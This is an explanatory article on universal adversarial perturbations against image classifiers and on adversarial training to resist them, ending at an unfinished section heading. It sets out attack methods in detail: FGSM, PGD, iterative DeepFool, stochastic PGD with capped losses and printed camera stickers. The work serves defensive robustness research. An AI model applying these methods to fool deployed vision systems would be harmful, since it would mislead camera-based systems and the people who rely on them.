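# Adversarial training against universal perturbations: shared and meta-learned methods

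## What is a universal perturbation, and what does training against one mean?

A universal perturbation is one fixed change, limited in size, that makes a machine-learning model err on most inputs when applied to them. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where it is a faint pattern of pixel values added to every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, were the first to show that such patterns exist for the leading networks of the time. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the model learns to correctly label inputs that an attack has altered. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, still count attacks of this general kind as a significant obstacle to using neural networks in practice.

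### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer stores the image as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. A neural network combines these numbers with its weights θ, a large set of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for every label, and returns the label with the highest probability.

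Training uses a loss L(θ, x, y) to measure how wrong the network's answer is for an image x with true label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Changing each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its gradient entry therefore lowers the loss. Training repeats this step thousands of times. Each step uses a batch, which is a small random sample of the training images (for example, 128), because computing the gradient over the whole training set would take too long.

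An attacker also uses the gradient of the loss, but holds the weights fixed and computes it with respect to the *pixels*. This gradient shows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

### Attacks on one input at a time

A per-input perturbation δ(x) is a change that an attacker computes for one particular image x. The change has to be limited, or the attacker could substitute a different picture. The limit, ε, is usually on the l-infinity norm, which is the largest absolute value in the perturbation. If ε = 8, the attacker may change all 150,528 numbers at once, each by at most 8 in either direction. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, so the same limit is written as 8/255. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) gives 10/255 as a popular choice for universal perturbations.

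Changes this small can do damage because they add up over many input numbers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* using a linear model, which multiplies each of n input numbers by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker shifts every input number by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. For a given m, the same barely visible shift moves the output ten times as far in an image with ten times as many pixels. Random noise has no such effect on average because its contributions tend to cancel.

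Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that neural networks behave linearly enough for this to carry over, and from the conjecture they derived a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta(x) = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, while networks of that type misclassified about 1% of clean digits.

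One large step is a crude way to climb, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh before each one:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big]$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the limit. For the l-infinity norm that only means clipping every entry to the range from −ε to ε. The attack normally starts from a random point within the limit. (The name says descent although the attack climbs, since raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.)

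### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta(x)|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta(x), y)\Big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over the data distribution, which is all the images the model might meet, weighted by how often it would meet them. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most. In the outer minimisation, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite these changes. In practice, the trainer draws a batch, runs PGD on every image in it against the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the altered images and updates the weights. The trainer then starts the attack again on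 the next batch.

The worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so it is not obvious that the gradient at the altered images gives the right direction for updating them. Danskin's theorem guarantees this for smooth functions and exact maxima, but neural networks meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily throughout their training runs.

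Training on random noise protects a network much less against an attack than training on the attack itself. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as FGSM's perturbations, FGSM still caused errors on 86.2% or 90.4% of the images, depending on the type of noise. Training on FGSM's own output reduced the error rate to 17.9%, but that figure measures resistance to FGSM only. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large ε overfit to that narrow kind of perturbation and have no robustness against PGD.

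Measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack used in testing. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2 under a limit of ε = 8. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Each figure under attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, because no attack is sure to find that perturbation.

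### One perturbation for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern δ that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' definition, the size of δ must stay within the limit ε, and adding δ to a random image must change the network's label with at least a preset probability. They tested six networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With ε = 10 and a pattern computed from 10,000 images, the label changed on between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 other images, depending on the network.

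This quantity, the fooling rate, differs slightly from an error rate because it counts any change of label, including a change away from a wrong label. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, instead count errors against the true label. How many inputs make up "most" is a matter of convention, and in their classification experiments they look for the smallest perturbation that reaches an error rate of 75%. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack, as Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) define it in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, has to produce a label that the attacker specified.

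A universal patch replaces a small region of the image with arbitrary content and leaves the other pixels unchanged, so it is limited by the size of the region rather than by ε. It is the digital counterpart of a printed pattern placed in view of a camera. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher, 2021) used patches of 24 by 24 pixels on images of 64 by 64, about 14% of the picture, and placed them at random positions. Such a patch has to work at any position and on any image.

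Mummadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's architecture and weights, can feed it any input, and sees the outputs and gradients. The attacker may alter every pixel and has a set of images from the same distribution as the model's future inputs, but does not have those inputs themselves. Full access to the weights is a deliberately generous assumption, since a defence that holds under it also holds against attackers who know less. Without the future inputs, the attacker must compute the perturbation beforehand, whereas an attacker who uses per-input perturbations must see each image and run a fresh computation on it before the model receives it.

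Someone attacking a camera might be in that position. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed six small dots on transparent film with an office printer and fixed the film over a lens. Each dot appears as a faint blurred spot in the same place in every frame. They chose the dots' colours and positions to make ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse. In a video of 1,000 frames, shot from many angles and distances, the classifier recognised the keyboard in 271 frames and called it a mouse in 548. Odd camera angles alone can also cause mistakes, so the 548 "mouse" answers are better evidence of the attack's effect than the 729 frames in which the classifier failed to recognise the keyboard. On ordinary test photographs of keyboards without the attack, the classifier answered "mouse" 0% of the time.

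The sticker departs from the definition in two respects. First, Li and colleagues designed each sticker for one kind of object, so a sticker made for keyboards is universal only over views of keyboards. Second, the dots are translucent. A dot with opacity a and colour c changes a pixel value x to (1 − a)x + ac, so the size of the change depends on what lies behind the dot. The sticker's maker must still choose one pattern before the camera sees anything, which is the core of the threat model.

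### Three risks and their order

A risk is an average loss over the data distribution. Mummadi and colleagues distinguish three risks, which differ in what an attacker may do. Here, S is the set of allowed perturbations.

$$\rho_{exp}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{uni}(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\big]$$

$$\rho_{adv}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta(x) \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta(x), y)\Big]$$

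The expected risk is the average loss on clean inputs, which ordinary training reduces. The universal and adversarial risks both involve maximizing the loss over the perturbation δ and averaging over inputs, but in opposite order. For the universal risk, the attacker chooses a single δ to maximize the average loss over all inputs, while for the adversarial risk, the attacker chooses a separate δ for each input before the losses are averaged.

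If S contains the zero perturbation, then ρ_exp ≤ ρ_uni ≤ ρ_adv for any weights. The first inequality holds because the universal attacker can choose zero, which leaves the images unchanged and gives exactly the expected risk. The second holds because the per-input attacker can apply the strongest universal δ to every image, which matches the universal risk, and can increase the risk further wherever an image has a more damaging perturbation of its own.

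Four images and three perturbations make this concrete. Let S consist of 0, u and v, with these losses:

| Image | under 0 | under u | under v | worst for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The expected risk is 0.5, the average of the 0 column. A universal attacker must pick one of the three middle columns for all the images, and the highest average among them is 1. An attacker who can choose a perturbation for each image uses u on A and B and v on C and D, which gives an adversarial risk of 2.

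With cross-entropy, a loss of 0.5 means the true label got a probability of about 61%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. If there are only two labels, the model is right on all four clean images, wrong on two of them under the best universal choice, and wrong on all four under per-input attack. Neither u nor v makes the model misclassify most of the images, so neither would count as a universal perturbation. The universal risk is still well defined, and one can train the model to reduce it.

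Under patches, the universal risk could in principle fall below the expected risk, because a patch always overwrites something and the attacker cannot leave the input unchanged. The second inequality still holds. The inequalities relate exact maxima, but experiments measure only the losses their attacks reach, so a weak per-input attack can easily produce a lower loss than a thorough universal one.

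### Training against the universal risk

Training against universal perturbations means searching for weights θ that minimise ρ_uni. Ordinary adversarial training helps because ρ_adv is an upper bound on ρ_uni, so lowering it limits ρ_uni. Most implementations also include the clean loss and minimise λρ_adv + (1 − λ)ρ_exp, where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of robustness relative to accuracy on unaltered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the two terms equally. Mummadi and colleagues point out that this mixture combines an upper and a lower bound on the universal risk but never optimises the universal risk itself. In the table, the adversarial risk of 2 is double the universal risk, and a model trained against it must resist combinations of u and v that a universal attacker cannot produce.

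The direct approach is to run the inner maximisation on ρ_uni. Stochastic PGD does this by updating a single δ at each step, following the gradient of the average loss over a fresh sample of images. It needs many images to find a δ that works on unseen ones, so it is far too slow to repeat at every weight update.

Computing δ once and never updating it during training takes little compute but works poorly, and the table shows why. Suppose training against u lowers the losses of A and B under u from 2 to 1 and changes nothing else. The average loss under u drops from 1 to 0.5, but the universal risk stays at 1 because the attacker can switch to v.

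## How can one perturbation fool a model on most inputs?

A single pattern can change a network's predicted labels for most photographs, which is surprising because a change that alters the label of one photograph often does little to another. Attackers build such patterns either by adding up small steps computed for single images or by raising the average loss over many images. Researchers agree less on why the patterns exist. The main explanations concern the shape of the network's decision boundaries, the directions in which its layers are most sensitive, and the features it has learned for particular classes.

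### Adding up steps for single images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built their perturbations with DeepFool, an earlier attack that looks for the smallest change that alters one image's label. DeepFool searches for the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where two labels have equal scores. Let g(x) be the score of the current label minus the score of a rival label, so that g is zero on the boundary. If g were linear, the shortest step to the boundary would be

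$$r = -\frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x)$$

where the l2 norm ‖·‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Networks are not linear, so DeepFool takes this step towards the nearest rival label, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes.

The universal version starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of images one at a time. If δ already changes an image's label, the algorithm skips that image. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from x + δ, adds the resulting step to δ and brings δ back inside the size limit. A step for one image may undo the success on an earlier one, so the algorithm makes several passes and stops when the fooling rate on the set reaches a target. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, point out that there is no guarantee it will reach that target.

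The resulting patterns work almost as well on new images as on the 10,000 used to compute them. Among the six networks, GoogLeNet had the largest gap, with a fooling rate of 80.8% on the original images and 78.9% on new ones. Even a pattern computed from 500 images, fewer than one per ImageNet class, changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of new images. Going through the images in a different order gives a different δ, nearly perpendicular to the first, although the two look similar.

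A pattern computed for one network also fools others. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a δ for each of the six networks, with ε = 10, and tested it on the other five. The next table gives each δ's fooling rate on its own network, and its highest and lowest rates on the others.

| δ computed for | Same network | Highest on another network | Lowest on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 71.8% (CaffeNet) | 42.1% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
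| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% (VGG-F) | 39.9% (VGG-16 and VGG-19) |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 46.2% (VGG-F) | 39.2% (VGG-16) |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 73.1% (VGG-19) | 55.8% (CaffeNet) |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% (VGG-16) | 53.6% (GoogLeNet) |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 50.5% (GoogLeNet) | 45.5% (VGG-19) |

VGG-16 and VGG-19 differ mainly in depth, and a pattern made for one fools the other nearly as often. Patterns transfer less well between unrelated designs, but the fooling rate never falls below 39%. An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can therefore compute δ on a different network and still expect it to change many labels.

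### Raising the average loss

Stochastic PGD skips the search for individual boundaries and climbs the average loss directly. With a fresh batch of m images at each step k, the update is:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x_i + \delta^{(k)}, y_i)\Big)\Big]$$

The average is a poor guide if L is plain cross-entropy, because cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose the attack could end at either of two perturbations, a or b, with these invented losses on three images:

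| Image | Loss under a | Loss under b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Average | 4.07 | 2 |
| Average with losses capped at 1.61 | 0.60 | 1.61 |

With two labels, a loss of 2 means a wrong answer and a loss of 0.1 means a right one. Perturbation b fools the model on all three images, while a fools it on only one. But a has twice the average loss, because under a the model gives image 1's true label a probability of about six in a million. Capping each image's loss gives b the higher average. It also changes the attack's next step, because an image whose loss is above the cap has zero gradient and no longer affects the step's direction.

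Mummadi and colleagues call the problem a winner-takes-all tendency and use the cap in the table, −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61, so the attack gains nothing by pushing the true label's probability below 20%. Shafahi and colleagues independently introduced a cap and tested it on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier, where the attack lowered accuracy further with a cap of 9 than with no cap. That cap is much looser because it takes effect only once the true label's probability has fallen to about 0.01%. When there are many classes, a tight cap may leave some images correctly labelled, because the true label can have a probability just under 20% and still be the most likely, and the attack gains nothing by lowering it further. The iterative DeepFool attack needs no cap because it stops working on an image as soon as the label changes.

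Shafahi and colleagues compared the two attacks on ImageNet, giving both the same 5,000 training images, ten passes over them and ε = 10. Their version of stochastic PGD, with the capped loss, did more damage in much less time:

| | InceptionV1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Validation accuracy, iterative DeepFool | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Validation accuracy, stochastic PGD | 19.8% | 22.5% |
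| Time, iterative DeepFool | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, stochastic PGD | 482 s | 953 s |

The comparison fixes the number of passes, so it doesn't show how well iterative DeepFool would do with more. Speed matters most for adversarial training, though, and stochastic PGD is clearly faster because it processes a whole batch with one gradient computation, while DeepFool solves a small optimisation problem for each image. The update rule also matters. On a CIFAR-10 network with 95.2% clean accuracy, the sign-based step above reduced accuracy to 13.8% at ε = 8, while a plain gradient step reduced it only to 42.6%.

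Recent attacks still work well against undefended networks, even when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) tested targeted universal attacks on seven networks trained on five datasets. On average, 79.4% of the attacked images received the attacker's chosen label and 12.6% were still classified correctly. The success rate ranged from 58.4% on GoogLeNet to 99.7% on a network that recognises the American Sign Language alphabet.

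An attacker can also find a universal perturbation without using gradients. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidate patterns, combines the ones that cause the most errors and randomly alters some pixels. After 64 generations, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 30.9% and GoogLeNet's from 69.8% to 40.6%. The vision transformer ViT-B/16, which has a different architecture, fell from 81.1% to 58.2%. These results can't be used to rank the evolutionary attack against stochastic PGD, because Wang and colleagues penalise the overall size of the pattern instead of limiting the largest change to any pixel.

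### Directions that many images share

The shortest step r(x) from an image to the decision boundary is perpendicular to the boundary, so it gives the direction in which the boundary faces near that image. If these directions were unrelated from one image to the next, the best universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put that size at an l2 norm of about 20,000 for most ImageNet images. Their own perturbations had a norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. (A 4% distortion is often slightly visible, according to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), which is why the literature describes such patterns as "quasi-imperceptible".)

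To see how much the directions have in common, they scaled r(x) to length 1 for many images and made the results the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the columns' total squared length, then the next most important perpendicular direction, and so on. Each singular value measures how much its direction accounts for. The singular values fell much faster for the network CaffeNet than for random columns, so a few directions captured much of the variation in CaffeNet's matrix.

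They then tested whether the shared directions change the model's labels for new images. A random vector of norm 2,000 changed the label of 10% of the images. A random combination of the first 100 shared directions, with the same norm, changed 38%, and the perturbation from their algorithm changed 85%. The shared directions clearly matter, but the test compares a random combination of them with an optimised perturbation, so it does not show how much of the 85% they explain.

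*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports the same rapid decay for FGSM perturbations of handwritten digits, but it found no shared direction among the per-input perturbations in adversarially trained models. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) adds a theorem explaining why the leading shared direction of the classifier's gradients works as a universal perturbation. The theorem applies to the exact direction for the whole data distribution and does not address how well a sample of images approximates it.

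### Boundaries that curve around the images

If the decision boundaries are flat, shared directions alone don't explain how one perturbation can fool a model on most inputs. In a linear classifier with two labels, cat and dog, a perturbation that moves cats across the boundary moves dogs further into their own region, so it can fool the model on at most half of a balanced dataset. For flat boundaries, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) therefore proves only that there is a small δ such that either δ or −δ changes the label of most images. The size of δ grows with √m, where m is the number of dimensions needed to contain the directions r(x). In deep networks m is typically larger than the number of classes, which makes the bound too large to explain why universal perturbations are so small.

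Curvature removes both difficulties. Suppose an image lies at distance 1 from the nearest point of the boundary, and δ moves it sideways, at right angles to the shortest route. The image never crosses a flat boundary, because it moves parallel to it. But if the boundary bends around the image in a circle of radius R, the image crosses after moving sideways by √(2R − 1), which is 3 for R = 5. By symmetry, −δ works as well as δ. A direction along which the boundary bends in this way for many images is therefore a good candidate for a universal perturbation, even if the shortest routes r(x) have nothing in common.

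In their theorem, the boundary near each image lies inside a circle of radius 1/κ, for most directions in a shared subspace of m dimensions. Leaving out a factor that depends on the share of images to be fooled, a universal perturbation then exists with a size of about

$$\frac{1}{\kappa\sqrt{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

in units of the distance from image to boundary. The more sharply the boundary curves, the smaller the perturbation.

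The proof also gives a recipe for an attack, which the *Analysis* tests on LeNet, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took 100 images, measured the curvature at the boundary point nearest each image, and averaged the results to find the directions in which the boundary curves most. Random vectors from the space spanned by those directions changed the labels of nearly 85% of unseen images. Their norm was one fifth of the norm at which random noise fools most images. The iterative DeepFool attack reached a similar rate but required at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the space of shortest routes r(x) did worse.

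Perturbations from the iterative DeepFool attack provide further evidence. The attack does not explicitly search for curvature, yet its perturbations lay along directions where the boundary was strongly curved, whereas it was almost flat along random directions. The curved directions also overlapped between LeNet and another network trained on the same images, which would help explain why perturbations transfer between networks. The main weakness is scale, since the 85% comes from a small network on small images with ten classes, and for ImageNet networks the *Analysis* relies on cross-sections of the boundary.

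This explanation can hold alongside accounts that seem to conflict with it, such as Goodfellow and colleagues', which blame adversarial vulnerability on the linearity of networks. Linearity is enough to make a per-input perturbation work, but a universal perturbation has to work on images on different sides of the same boundary.

### Sensitive directions inside the network

A network consists of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the output of the layer before. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for the change to the input that disturbs one of the early or middle layers most. For a small δ, the output f of a layer changes by approximately J(x)δ. Here J(x), the Jacobian, is the table of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. They chose δ to make this change as large as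 possible over a batch of images at once:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty = \varepsilon}\; \sum_j \big\|J(x_j)\,\delta\big\|_q^q$$

They set q = 10, which gives most weight to the outputs that change most. The solution is a generalised form of the leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. For one layer of VGG-19 and 64 images, the stacked matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, so they never construct it in full. They start from a guess for δ, multiply it by the Jacobian and its transpose, rescale the result and repeat.

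The method uses no labels or decision boundaries. With 64 images and ε = 10, it still reached fooling rates of up to 60% on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. With 16 images, it reached 56% on VGG-19. Multiplying δ by −1 doesn't change the objective, so the method only finds a direction that strongly disturbs the layer. The remaining, nonlinear layers have to turn that disturbance into a wrong label.

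A larger disturbance does not reliably cause more errors. The VGG-19 layer with the highest fooling rate (60%) had a singular value of 785, while a later layer with a value of 3,064 reached only 52%. Singular values are hard to compare across layers because their scales can differ. Khrulkov and Oseledets noticed that layers close to the input tended to give the best perturbations and that the patterns resembled images known to activate edge detectors. They suggest that the patterns work by filling the picture with false edges, and that the patterns transfer between networks because all image networks learn to detect edges.

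### Features of a dominant class

False edges do not explain which wrong label the network gives. An attacker limited to one pattern can efficiently cause errors by making every image look like the same class, because the network then misclassifies every image from the other classes. With 1,000 equally common classes, that is 99.9% of the images.

Untargeted attacks also tend to push many images toward the same label, although no target label is specified. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recorded which label most images of each class received under attack on GoogLeNet. They found that the classes fell into separate groups, each leading mostly to one "dominant" label, and they conjecture that these labels occupy large regions of the space of images. Mummadi and colleagues, who used stochastic PGD on a different network and 200 ImageNet classes, found a stronger concentration, with nearly all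 attacked images assigned to the same wrong class.

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, explain the concentration by treating the perturbation as an input itself. They correlated the network's lists of scores for an image alone, a perturbation alone and the two together. They concluded that universal perturbations contain dominant features and that images act like noise added to them. If so, it should hardly matter which images are used to compute δ. They confirmed this by computing targeted universal perturbations from unrelated images, without any of the network's training data.

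Measurements inside the network support this account. Sun and colleagues converted each layer's activations into probabilities and computed their entropy, which is low when a few neurons dominate and high when many are about equally active. Clean and attacked images had similar entropy in the early layers, but in the deep layers the attacked images had much lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with unrelated images, because they used targeted perturbations, and any input that a network confidently assigns to one class may have low entropy in its last layers.

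Universal perturbations may exploit the same features that the network needs for ordinary classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, tracked class scores as they moved images along particular directions in image space, and found that classes tend to be tied to specific directions. Networks were most vulnerable along the same directions they relied on to classify clean images. On this view, a defence cannot remove the vulnerable directions without losing accuracy.

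When Mummadi and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, the successful perturbations no longer sent all the images to one wrong class but spread them over many. They therefore recommend repeating the experiments of Jetley and colleagues on adversarially trained models. The spread is consistent with the finding that per-input perturbations of such models share no common direction, though the two results come from different datasets.

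The geometric and feature explanations are compatible. A direction along which many boundaries curve could also raise one class's score on every image, and none of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations.

### Adding structure without erasing it

A per-input perturbation can both add false details to an image and remove real ones. A universal perturbation can only do the first reliably. Consider two neighbouring pixels and a perturbation that adds 4 to the left one and subtracts 4 from the right one:

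| Image | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 108 | 104, 104 | the edge disappears |
| B | 108, 100 | 112, 96 | the edge doubles in contrast |
| C | 100, 100 | 104, 96 | a new edge appears |

An attacker who sees image A can choose this perturbation to erase its edge, but one who must choose in advance doesn't know whether the next image will be A, B or C. Over many images, the gradients that would erase particular edges point in different directions and largely cancel, while those that would add evidence for one class accumulate. Details that appear in the same place in every image would be an exception. A universal patch also differs because it erases whatever it covers.

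Mummadi and colleagues observed the contrast in street scenes, using a defended network that labels every pixel. They computed a per-input and a universal perturbation, both meant to make the network output the same false scene. The per-input perturbation added vegetation from the false scene and weakened real edges, such as windowsills. The universal one instead added stronger patterns from the false scene. They showed this for only one image, but the argument from cancelling gradients does not depend on that image.

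Because a universal attacker can only add a pattern, fooling a defended network takes a larger and more recognisable one. On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues found that universal perturbations for an undefended network looked like fine noise, while those for strongly defended networks had smooth, sometimes object-like shapes. On ImageNet, however, Shafahi and colleagues found less visible structure in perturbations for a defended network than in those for an undefended one. Perturbation size probably explains the difference. Shafahi and colleagues kept ε at 10, where the attack on the defended network mostly failed, whereas Mummadi and colleagues increased the size until the network made errors on 75% of the images.

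## Why is it costly to train against adversarial perturbations?

Adversarial training runs an attack before every weight update, and the attack accounts for most of the computation. Training with per-input attacks typically takes several times as much computation as standard training, while running a thorough universal attack at every update would take hundreds of times as much. Early defences avoided this by using perturbations computed in advance or updated only occasionally. The models learned to resist those perturbations but remained vulnerable to new ones.

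### Counting pass pairs

Almost all the computation in training goes into passes through the network. A forward pass computes the loss of a batch, and a backward pass computes the gradient of that loss. Together they make a pass pair. Standard training needs one pass pair per update. Adversarial training with K-step PGD needs one for each PGD step and another for the update itself, so Metzen and colleagues count K + 1 pass pairs per update.

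CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With batches of 128, one epoch (a pass through the whole training set) takes 391 updates.

| Training method | Pass pairs per update | Pass pairs per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 391 |
| 7-step PGD on each input | 8 | 3,128 |
| Fresh 200-step universal attack | 201 | 78,591 |

The last row assumes that the universal attack also uses batches of 128. Mummadi and colleagues ran 200 steps when they tested their CIFAR-10 networks, but with only 16 images per step. Batches that small would reduce the total to the equivalent of 26 full pass pairs per update, but would make the gradient noisier. Metzen and colleagues tested their classifiers with 2,500 steps of 64 images each, and repeated the attack for 21 combinations of step size and momentum. Running this attack just once before each update would bring the total to 1,251 pass pairs.

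The number of pass pairs only approximates running time. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Metzen and colleagues needed about 11 hours on one graphics processor for standard training and about 47 hours for adversarial training with K = 5 attack steps per update. That is 4.3 times as long, rather than the six times predicted by counting pass pairs, probably because an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights, which make up a large part of a normal backward pass. Each attack step per update still added about seven hours to the training run, so 200 steps per update would take about two months.

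### Why a universal attack takes so long

A per-input attack can compute the gradient of its image's loss exactly at every step, while a universal attack can only estimate the gradient of the average loss from a batch. The gradients for the images in a batch point in different directions, and the next batch may undo part of the last step. For a patch, the estimate also varies with the patch's position. If the attack stops after a few steps on one batch, it finds a perturbation δ that raises the loss on those images but may have little effect on others.

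Universal attacks also become stronger with more training images. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier using different numbers of training images. The attack fooled the classifier on 17.1% of unseen images when trained on 50 images, 80.2% when trained on 10,000, and 85.1% when trained on the full training set. On ImageNet, Shafahi and colleagues found that their attack on Inception-V3 became much stronger once it used more than 1,000 images, the number of classes in the dataset.

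The work of computing a universal perturbation δ loses value as soon as the model trains on it, because the update lowers the loss under δ and the attacker can switch to another perturbation. Each update changes the weights only slightly, but the changes accumulate. Running the full attack again before each update would solve the problem, but Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, ruled this out as unfeasible because a universal perturbation takes several orders of magnitude longer to compute than a per-input one. Their attack ran for 10,000 to 20,000 steps.

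### Defending against a stronger attacker than necessary

Per-input adversarial training is practical on small datasets and protects against universal perturbations. Shafahi and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks under a universal attack with ε = 8. The attack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained network from 95.2% to 9.2%, but that of a network trained with seven-step PGD only from 87.25% to 86.1%. However, the PGD-trained network was about eight points less accurate on clean images.

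Part of that loss is unnecessary if the only threat is a universal perturbation. Per-input training discourages the network from relying on details such as faint edges, which only an attacker who sees the image can reliably erase.

Mummadi and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls as the ε used in training grows. Their measure of robustness, the universal robustness radius, is the smallest perturbation size at which their universal attack reaches a 75% error rate. It is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed at a smaller size. The next table gives their results on CIFAR-10 for per-input training with four PGD steps and λ = 0.9.

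| Training | Clean accuracy | Universal robustness radius |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| Per-input, ε = 2 | 91.45% | 32.9 |
| Per-input, ε = 8 | 82.97% | 50.6 |
| Per-input, ε = 14 | 76.35% | 58.3 |
| Per-input, ε = 26 | 68.20% | 59.8 |

Training against per-input perturbations of size ε = 2 more than doubles the radius and lowers accuracy by less than two points. As ε increases further, each additional point of lost accuracy brings a steadily smaller gain in radius. Raising ε from 14 to 26 lowers accuracy by another eight points and adds almost nothing to the radius.

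Per-input attacks are stronger than universal ones and were especially hard to defend against on ImageNet. According to Shafahi and colleagues, as of 2020 no ImageNet model could resist untargeted per-input perturbations with ε = 10, a common size for universal attacks. Defences against per-input attacks concentrated on smaller perturbations, because a size of 2 was often enough to do considerable damage to a normally trained classifier.

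A model can still become more robust to universal perturbations without withstanding per-input attacks at ε = 10. Mummadi and colleagues ran per-input training on 200 ImageNet classes, with λ = 1. At ε = 2, the universal robustness radius rose from 8.4 to 20.2, while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 74.8%. At ε = 10, the radius rose to 27.9, but clean accuracy fell much further, to 63.5%.

### A fixed pool and a generator

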